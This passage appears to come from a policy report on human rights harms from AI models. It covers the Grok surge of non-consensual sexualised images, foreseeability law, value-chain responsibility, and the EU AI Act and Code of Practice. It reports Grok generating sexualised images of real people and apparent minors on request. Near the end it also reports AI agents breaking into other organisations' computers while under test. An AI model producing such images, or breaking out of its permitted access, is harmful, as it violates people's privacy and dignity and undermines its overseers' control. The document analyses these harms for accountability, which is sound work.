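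In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that such jumps came from how answers were scored. The correct answer to 347 + 285 is 632, but under all-or-nothing scoring 631 earns no more credit than 9. Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many pieces of the answer, usually digits, they would have to add, delete or change to correct it. On that measure the models improved smoothly, and the researchers could use the smooth curve to predict the jump in the all-or-nothing score, much as a small gain on each step can turn failure into success on a 20-step task.

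The science committee of the US House of Representatives took this to mean that rigorous statistics had "debunked" the earlier paper. As CSET explains, the two papers disagreed less than that. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing marking could make gradual gains look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that all-or-nothing marking may matter more in practice, since an almost correct sum is of little use to a shopkeeper. They also devised their smooth measures after others had found the jumps, which left open whether anyone could have devised such measures beforehand.

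Attempts to predict model performance have had mixed results. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but their next forecasts, for 2023, were much more accurate. These were forecasts of benchmark scores, and it may be even harder to work out what a score means for people. The RAND Corporation, for example, had groups of researchers spend hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, to find out whether the model helped. It didn't seem to, but there is no obvious smooth measure that would show at what size a future model would start to help.

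#### Why a smooth curve isn't enough

Even a predictable ability can surprise a rights assessor. Suppose five successive versions of the photograph model locate pictures with a typical error of 1,000 km, 100 km, 10 km, 1 km and 100 metres. Each version is ten times as accurate as the last, so an engineer could easily have predicted the fifth version's error from the first four.

A dissident who has secretly left her country is at risk from about the second version, which can often tell which country she is in. The woman from the café is fairly safe until the fifth, when a man could find her street and wait there. Neither point stands out on the curve. To find them, an assessor has to ask people who work with refugees or in shelters what a secret policeman or a former husband needs to know. The typical error also doesn't show how accurate the best guesses are. A model that is usually wrong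 by 100 km may still identify the exact house in one photograph out of twenty.

Wei and Schaeffer's dispute over emergence is about whether researchers can predict what a bigger model will do from the behaviour of smaller ones. The moment that matters most here is before release, when the developer already has the finished model and can test it. A tester who asks for an ability may find it even if nobody could have predicted it from smaller models.

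A test that finds no sign of an ability doesn't prove that the ability is absent, so Premise 2 still holds for abilities that nobody has thought of and for those that later tools create. But Premise 2 is a poor excuse for missing an ability that the developer could have named and tested in a minute.

### Grok and the altered photographs

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. A recently added feature let users alter pictures of real people with a few words such as "remove her clothes", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Users needed no editing software or skill, and Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account.

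The people in the photographs had usually not asked for the images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), its report on the data, found that more than 95% were replies to another post, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the posts asked for an image. Only about 6% of the images that AI Forensics collected showed recognisable public figures, so most of the rest were probably of ordinary users or minor influencers.

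Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the *New York Times*. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, each estimated how many of these images were sexualised.

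| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to about 9 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | Just over half, with no estimate of the total |

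All three relied on AI models to classify the pictures, and the newspaper and AI Forensics checked some by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw counts behind CCDH's estimates. CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images, which gives its estimate of 3 million. If the sample was random, sampling error would be only about 30,000 in either direction. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338. Because that count is small, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly.

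Chance therefore explains little of the difference between 1.8 million and 3 million. CCDH included men and children and counted swimwear, while the newspaper counted only women and tried to be conservative. Neither figure measures human rights harms, because some people asked for bikini pictures of themselves as a joke. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photographs or determined whether anyone had consented. Still, if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images were made without consent, that would be 180,000 violations in nine days.

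Such a picture interferes with a woman's right to privacy and may damage her reputation. Article 34 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to protect children from sexual exploitation. In most of the cases involving minors that Bouchaud describes, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and other users then asked Grok to sexualise it. The harm is difficult to remedy in either case. One woman demanded on 5 January that somebody delete a picture of her, but anyone who had seen the post could have kept a copy.

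#### What X and the regulators did

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cited reporting by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the person had not consented.

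Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence, including on how X had assessed the risk of illegal content. It was still deciding whether X had complied with its duties and had not yet issued a provisional finding.

X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. TechSpot (2026) reported that X also said people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026).

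#### Who had warned of it?

The most official warning, a taxonomy from the UN's B-Tech project, was also the most general. It covered ten human rights that generative AI might harm, and *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* (Lazzaro, 2024) described it in *Fortune* in June 2024, 18 months before the surge. An engineer can't tell from such a list which feature to hold back, and the taxonomy alone would be weak evidence that anyone should have expected what Grok did. But a company that had worked through the list before adding a photograph editor would have had to ask how the editor could affect each right.

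More specific warnings came from earlier abuse. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake pictures and videos of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Specialised "nudifying" tools also existed already. xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual material in August 2025, so it must have known that some users wanted such images. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who studies image-based abuse, wrote in January that none of it should have come as a surprise, because Grok's makers had designed it with fewer guardrails than its competitors. Her comment came after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the forum and Spicy Mode, which anyone could have seen beforehand.

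A search would have cost almost nothing. Before the launch, one tester could have uploaded a photograph of a colleague who had agreed to it and typed "put her in a bikini". After the launch, somebody could have looked at a few of the pictures. If 41% of images are sexualised, the chance that ten random ones include none is

(1 − 0.41)^10 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. Outsiders noticed at once. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, was finding roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, in only the part of the stream it was watching. X took another eight days to restrict the feature.

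X may also have made it harder for others to look for these harms. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, was studying AI-generated sexual images on X, a problem that extends well beyond Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the company blocked this research. This is AlgorithmWatch's own account, but if it is accurate, it weakens any claim by X that nobody could have known about the harms.

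X and xAI therefore knew or could easily have known about this kind of harm, and a simple search would have shown them the form it took. We would need internal documents to know whether anyone there foresaw it and went ahead, and neither company responded to the *New York Times*. The scale was harder to predict, since few people would have guessed 4.4 million images in nine days. But undressing even one woman in public is a serious harm, and a company can see that without knowing the scale.

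Grok is also a poor example of a capability overhang. Image models had been able to do this for years, and X added a way to call on one under anybody's photograph. The case should make people suspicious when a company blames the unpredictability of AI for harms it did not look for.

### Does the harm come from the setting?

Some researchers think it makes little sense to look for harms in a model. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of an email that tricks people into opening a malicious file. The text may be an ordinary request to read an attachment, and only the attachment makes it an attack. A model that sees just the text can't tell the difference, so they would place most defences downstream of the model, for instance in email filters.

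The images fit this argument fairly well, because testing an image generator cannot show whether the person in a photograph consented to the edit. A swimwear shop might edit a photograph of a model it hired in exactly the way that a stranger edits a photograph of his neighbour, and only the neighbour's lack of consent makes the second edit a violation.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rule covering every use of a model has to ignore most of what makes each use risky, because a children's story, a legal brief and a piece of software raise quite different concerns. The uses share only technical properties, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it, and rules based on these are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A limit on computation may apply to a harmless climate model but not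 to a bot that spreads false stories and needs little computation.

Companies can also avoid a technical rule by changing their methods. When the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The new crops fell outside the rules, though Wang and colleagues note that these crops may be at least as risky. The researchers therefore want regulators to focus on uses and consequences. They also doubt that a developer's tests before release can reveal concrete harms.

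Some uses have no deployer whom a regulator could hold to account. A teenager who downloads an open image model and makes a fake nude of a classmate on his own laptop did not develop the model and is not using a company's service. The police can act afterwards, if the classmate finds out. On X there was a company in charge, but the 20,000 images that AI Forensics collected came from requests by about 8,500 users. Pursuing those users one at a time would have taken years, whereas X sharply reduced the number of images with one change on 8 January.

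A single change to a model can also do harm in every setting at once. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter its users reached people looking for recipes as well as people in despair. Regulators who looked only at uses would have had to discover the same fault separately in cooking, medicine and schools.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the companies at the top of the chain should not escape responsibility, since there are few of them and they control the systems they release. They would allow technical rules when regulating the use directly is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They name non-consensual intimate images as a candidate, because people can make them instantly, cheaply and in huge numbers. A rule might require image generators to include filters, although Wang and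 colleagues acknowledge that users have often evaded existing ones.

Whether a picture is a violation depends on the setting, but a developer may still be able to foresee the violation, because it usually knows something about the settings. X knew that its network was full of photographs people had posted of themselves, and that strangers could reply to them.

Wang and colleagues also suggest looking for harms without listing a model's capabilities, by asking what has held a harm back and whether AI removes that obstacle. Their example is biological weapons, where attackers still need laboratories and materials. The same method works for sexual images. Before Grok, a man who wanted to digitally undress a neighbour had to find a specialised tool, upload her picture and find an audience. Each step put some people off. With Grok, he only had to post one short reply, which the neighbour's existing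 audience could see. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, similarly said that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Somebody at X could have made that comparison before the launch without knowing anything about how the model worked.

### What "reasonably foreseeable" means in law

Foreseeability limits most legal liability. Wang and colleagues give the familiar example that telephone makers aren't liable for crimes people plan by telephone. They think many uses of general-purpose models are similarly hard or impossible to foresee. If courts accepted that as a defense for any particular harm, developers would rarely be liable.

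But courts have long separated the kind of harm from the way it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion nobody would have expected. The House of Lords still held the workmen's employer liable, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. The test also concerns what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a defendant is not excused by having given the matter no thought. By analogy, a company that should have expected users to make sexual images of strangers could not escape liability by saying it had never imagined a particular prompt.

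Another approach is to require companies to look for harms. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessment before making any significant change to their service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). If the regulator Ofcom finds that X added a significant feature without doing this, X will have broken the law whether or not it could have predicted the result. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

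#### The European ban

The European Union made foreseeability part of a new ban in its AI Act. After the outcry over Grok, Spain proposed adding non-consensual intimate images to the practices the Act prohibits. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

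A system is not banned merely because it can produce such material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the two ways a provider can break the rule. The provider can build a system for that purpose, or it can offer one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Deployers break the rule only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material.

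A tester can check whether these words apply. If an ordinary user types a plain request 20 times and gets a forbidden picture 15 times, the outcome is reproducible, and a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable. If a specialist has to retrain the model first, the rule probably doesn't apply. The law's introductory recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, concludes that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

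As worded, the ban is narrower than the abuse on X. A realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini may show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity, and CCDH counted many such pictures. The Commission's guidelines may settle which pictures the ban covers, but they are still in draft. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that they are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

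The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Enforcement has started unevenly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* describes research by a German think tank that found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act.

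#### How unpredictability can excuse neglect

Suppose two companies sell the same photo app. One spends £20,000 on testing, discovers that the app can find people's homes, and now has a report proving that it knew. The other does no testing. If legal liability depended only on what a company actually knew, the second company would be safer, and its lawyers might advise it never to test.

A rule about what is *reasonably* foreseeable removes that advantage by judging a company on what a sensible search would have found. The rule needs a limit, because a court that already knows about the harm can always think of a test that would have caught it. The limit should depend on how bad the harm would be and how much effort the search would take. It would be unfair to expect a company to run 24 million test conversations, but reasonable to expect it to try a single request to undress a colleague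 in a photograph. A company that searched and recorded what it tried is in a much better position to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Real uncertainty about harms is also a reason to take more care. If xAI couldn't predict what people would do with a photo editor, it could have given the feature to a few thousand users first and looked at the first hundred pictures they made.

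## Who must look for rights harms: the model's developer or those who build on it?

Before a court can judge a company on what a sensible search for harms would have found, someone has to decide which company should have searched. A man trying to track down the woman from the café may rely on one company's model, a second company's app and a detective agency that bought the app. Each of the three can say that looking for such harms was another's job.

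The main international answer comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Human rights specialists apply the Principles to companies in every industry, although they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under Guiding Principle 13 (Global NAPs), a company has to avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It also has to try to prevent harms directly linked to its products or services by a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to them. Ruggie (2016), who drafted the Principles, stressed in a letter to the head of the International Labour Organization that causing harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it each carry a different responsibility. BSR applies these three categories to generative AI.

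| Involvement | What it means | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's actions alone are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | The company enables or encourages somebody else to cause the harm | Stop contributing, press the others to stop, and help to provide a remedy |
| Directly linked | The company's product or service has a connection with the harm, but the company did not contribute | Press those responsible to stop; helping with a remedy is optional |

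*Leverage* is a company's power to change what others do. A developer has a lot of leverage if it can cut off a customer's access to its model, but almost none once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

BSR divides the value chain into suppliers of training data, model developers, downstream developers, deployers and individual users. Suppose a picture library supplied the model developer with holiday photographs labelled with their coordinates. A two-person firm then built the photo app, and a detective at the agency used it to find the woman for her former husband.

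The agency causes the harm, because tracking her down is enough to invade her privacy. The two-person firm made the search possible and could have foreseen it, so it contributes if it did nothing to stop people from using the app to find strangers. The developer is probably only linked to the harm if it tested whether the model could locate people, added safeguards and warned its customers, but it probably contributed if it never looked. The picture library is probably only linked, unless it supplied private photographs without permission, which would be a separate privacy harm.

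BSR treats the categories as a spectrum. A company's place on it depends largely on its safeguards and on how foreseeable the harm was. An app built to undress people in photographs violates their rights even when customers use it as intended, so its maker causes the harm. The maker of a general image generator with no safeguards against nude pictures of real people contributes to the harm. With effective safeguards, that company could be only linked to the harm, and it would then no longer have to help remedy it.

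This gives companies a reason to look for harms, but it may not help the woman. If her former husband uses the app himself, he causes the harm, and the Guiding Principles cover only states and companies. If all the companies took adequate care, none has to provide a remedy, and she can turn only to the police and the courts. Companies may also judge their own safeguards generously. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which is a reason to want somebody else to decide what counts as adequate.

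Some companies can't shift responsibility to others in the chain because they fill several of its roles themselves. For ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies some of the training data, develops the model, builds the app and offers it to the public. xAI was in a similar position with Grok. A developer can argue that it is too far from the user only when the user reaches its model through another company's product. Where several companies share responsibility for a remedy, BSR recommends that one of them coordinate it, so that the injured person doesn't have to deal with companies blaming each other.

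In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. According to Ropes & Gray's *OECD publishes responsible AI due diligence guidance for multinational enterprise*, the guidance addresses companies that supply inputs for AI, take part in an AI system's life cycle, or use AI in any industry. Embedding Project's *Responsible AI due diligence* describes a six-step process that includes identifying actual and potential harms, preventing them and tracking the results. The OECD therefore expects all of these companies to look for harms. But OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from a network of civil society groups, criticises the text for not identifying the many risks that AI poses to people. A small company following the guidance would still have to work out what to look for.

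### One phrase in the AI Act

In the EU's AI Act, unlike the UN and OECD texts, the duties come with fines. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues reproduce the legal definition in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and it has three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
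- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain.

The second part of the definition mentions fundamental rights, but the dispute is about the first. On a narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if the most advanced capabilities create it or make it substantially worse. On a broad reading, a risk is systemic if a model with those capabilities poses it to a great many people. If a new model discriminates against job applicants just as older ones did, it poses a systemic risk on the broad reading but not on the narrow one.

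The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Their third draft, in March 2025, listed some risks that developers must assess and others that they might consider. Risks to fundamental rights were on the second list, along with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

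*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, quotes the drafters' explanation that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission from CDT's European office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, reports two more reasons: that risks to rights arise more clearly in a finished system than in a model, and the narrow reading of the definition.

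The point about finished systems has some force, because developers know little about later uses and, as BSR notes, a safeguard that suits one product can spoil another. A chatbot for children should never write "I will kill you", but a novelist may need that sentence. This is a good reason not to expect developers to fix every harm in the model, but a weaker reason for them not to look for harms, since a developer that finds its model writes threats to children can warn the companies that make children's products.

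#### The objections

CDT argued that the other laws leave large gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply only to certain high-risk systems, and a product built on an advanced model may not be one of them. The maker of a high-risk system must manage only the risks to rights that it can reasonably reduce by changing the system's design or providing technical information, so its duty may not cover a fault in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Data protection law applies to some AI models, but regulators decide which ones case by case.

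The optional list also weakened other safeguards. Outside assessors would check only the risks the developer had selected, so a developer that left out discrimination would not have to let anyone else assess it. Nor would the developer have to decide in advance how much discrimination was unacceptable. Companies building on the model would receive little information about it, even though the draft relied on them to find the harms.

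CDT also disputed the assumption that advanced capabilities are unrelated to risks to rights. It cited research on African American English in which larger models processed the dialect better but could also show more bias against its speakers. If that pattern holds in the newest models, the narrow reading would cover this kind of discrimination too.

The joint letter relied on legislators who had negotiated the Act and said they had not intended such a narrow definition. They described systemic risks as inherently significant because of their reach or foreseeable effects. This largely restates the second part of the definition and does not explain what "specific to" adds. On the wording alone, the drafters have the better argument. CDT has better evidence elsewhere in the Act. One of its introductory recitals gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risks, and developers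 must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be odd to make developers report such harms but never require them to look for them.

The drafters did not apply the narrow reading strictly either. They put harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, although less advanced models can persuade people too. Hackenburg and colleagues had made a small open model roughly as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. If manipulation belongs on the list because the newest models are better at it, so does any harm to rights that worsens as models improve.

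### What the final Code requires

The final Code, published in July 2025, gives fundamental rights a larger place than the third draft did. Under Measure 2.1, a developer lists the risks its model could pose that might be systemic, then analyses them to decide which are. It must also treat four named risks as systemic whatever the analysis shows.

| Part of Appendix 1 | What it contains | How the developer uses it |
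|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights | To compile the first list |
| 1.2 | Three essential characteristics of a systemic risk and six contributing ones | To decide which risks are systemic |
| 1.3 | Possible sources of risk, including capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" | To understand how each risk could arise |
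| 1.4 | Weapons of mass harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | To identify the risks it must always assess |

Appendix 1.1 gives examples that developers "will draw upon" when they compile the list. They include risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Developers therefore now have to consider these risks.

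A developer can still drop these harms at the next step. The first essential characteristic of a systemic risk in Appendix 1.2 is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Reaching many people and being difficult or impossible to reverse correspond closely to scope and remediability in human rights practice, but they are only contributing characteristics. A harm doesn't count as systemic, however grave and widespread it is, if the developer concludes that it isn't specific to the most advanced models.

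Mental health shows how this could work in practice. Suppose that an old model gives a dangerous reply in 10% of conversations with people who are planning suicide, and a new model does so in 2%. The developer lists the risk, because Appendix 1.1 includes public mental health. It then observes that older models pose the same risk and are worse, so the risk can't be specific to the new model's advanced capabilities. If 1.5 million people have such conversations every week, the new model still gives dangerous replies to

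1,500,000 × 0.02 = 30,000 people a week.

The four mandatory risks don't cover these people either. The Code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, but nobody is targeting the people in these conversations. The developer may well test for the harm anyway, as OpenAI now does, but the Code would not require it to write out scenarios, set a limit on acceptable risk or bring in outside evaluators.

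The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could reject this reasoning. Under the Code, developers are to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where there is doubt. The AI Office could argue that the new model converses better, which attracts more people in distress and keeps them talking longer. That would tie the risk to an advanced capability. The outcome would then depend on evidence about why people confide in the model, and the developer is most likely to have that evidence.

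Non-consensual intimate images raise the same problem, because people could make them with much older models. The EU's new ban requires safeguards against such images whether or not the model is advanced. The ban closes the gap for one harm, but lawmakers would need a separate ban for every other harm the definition leaves out.

#### The case for a short list

The chairs who led the drafting defended a narrow scope in a statement published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific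 to the frontier of capabilities.

A regulator with a small staff may do more good by checking four catastrophic risks thoroughly than by checking forty superficially. Restricting a new model also achieves less if anyone can do the same harm with an old one, but this argument carries little weight under the Guiding Principles, which hold a company responsible for a harm it contributes to even if another company would have taken its place. The argument also ignores how many people a tool reaches, which set Grok apart from earlier undressing tools.

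The first argument is better, but it only supports keeping the list of thorough assessments short. Developers already have to compile the longer list of risks, and they could still run an ordinary test on each remaining serious risk to rights and record the result. This would take far less work than a full assessment.

### The deployer's assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some deployers to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harms those people may suffer, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Deployers are well placed to answer these questions. A benefits office, for example, knows that many of its applicants are disabled and which of them have no one to help them appeal.

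Few deployers have to do this. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The detective agency is exempt, and so is an ordinary private employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants, even though the Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk.

A public deployer may also be exempt from the duty because its system isn't high-risk. A school that used the homework helper to grade pupils would have to assess the effects on their rights, but it probably wouldn't have to if the helper only explained fractions. Pupils could still ask the helper about hunger, since the underlying model is the same in both cases.

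#### Did the Omnibus postpone it?

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that the impact assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them, but that many high-risk duties will apply only from 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include education, recruitment and public benefits.

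Article 27 almost certainly moved with them, since it applies only to high-risk systems. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026) lists it among the duties that would move from August 2026 to December 2027, but describes the proposal as it stood before the final negotiations. ECNL, a group that works on civil society law, warns in *AI Omnibus* that companies are likely to use the delay to rush non-compliant systems onto the market.

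The amendments may also make the assessments narrower. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes "greater allowances" for them, and EDRi explains that deployers can refer to an existing data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work where the questions overlap. But checking how a grading system stores essays doesn't tell a school whether the system gives lower marks to dyslexic pupils. EDRi fears that some deployers will treat the data protection assessment as if it covered both questions.

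### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

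The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered how they complied with copyright law. Intellectual property is a fundamental right in the EU, so the second set did concern one right. As Mondaq describes them, neither set covered discrimination or mental health, although questions about monitoring could reveal such harms.

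The Commission then turned to AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases, because the models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as answering that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. If the courts accept this, a developer's duties could begin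 before release, as soon as its safeguards fail.

The Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

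These investigations concern cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four mandatory risks. They may still protect rights, since the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal could have exposed patients' records. But a model can violate people's rights without escaping control. The Brussels Times reports that on the day the ban on undressing systems took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps on their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which can apply to a large app store but not to a small company with a harmful chatbot.

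### Which party can find which harms?

The parties best able to find a harm are often not required to look for it. The table shows how the AI Act divides this duty in five cases.

| Possible harm | Who can find it most easily | Who has to look under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model misleads voters on a large scale | Developer | Developer |
| A model judges people by their dialect in every product | Developer | Developer has to list the risk, but may conclude that it isn't systemic |
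| A benefits office's system wrongly rejects disabled applicants | Benefits office | System's maker and benefits office, probably from December 2027 |
| A private employer's system rejects older applicants | System's maker and employer | System's maker, from December 2027, if it can reasonably reduce the risk |
| A homework helper teaches a child to ignore hunger | Helper's maker and school | Probably nobody |

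Developers should look for harms that their models carry into every product, if only because of the cost. Suppose a good test for dialect prejudice costs $20,000 and 2,000 companies build on the model. If every company ran the test instead of the developer, the total would be $40 million, and most of the companies couldn't retrain the model if they found a problem. The AI Act requires developers to look for these harms only in the most advanced models, and the Code lets them set aside a risk that older models share.

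Someone at the six-person company is best placed to look for harms from the homework helper, because the company chose to sell to children and could ask a school counsellor what children type when they are unhappy. Data protection law may require the company to assess how it handles pupils' messages, but that assessment is unlikely to cover what the helper tells pupils about food. Many companion apps, study aids and wellness chatbots are probably in the same position. They are too ordinary to count as high-risk and too small for the Digital Services Act, and the advanced models inside them pose risks that older models also posed. A modest legal duty could require their makers to find out who uses the product, try the most serious requests those people might make, and report what goes wrong to the model's developer. The developer would have to disclose which risks it tested for and which it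 set aside, because a company of six can't search for everything and needs to know which risks nobody has tested for.

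## How can a model be tested for risks to human rights?

A company that has to look for harms to human rights needs tests that can find them, but the usual tests have other purposes. A capability benchmark counts correct answers, and a safety benchmark counts toxic replies or failures to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose two models each reply badly to 20 of 1,000 test requests, one with insults and the other with the home addresses of people in hiding. Both models score 98%, because the score doesn't account for who is harmed, how serious the harm is or whether it can be undone.

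Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful replies, also leaves gaps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that it usually ends as soon as harmful text appears. The testers then don't know whether anyone could have used the text, or whether a search engine would have been just as useful.

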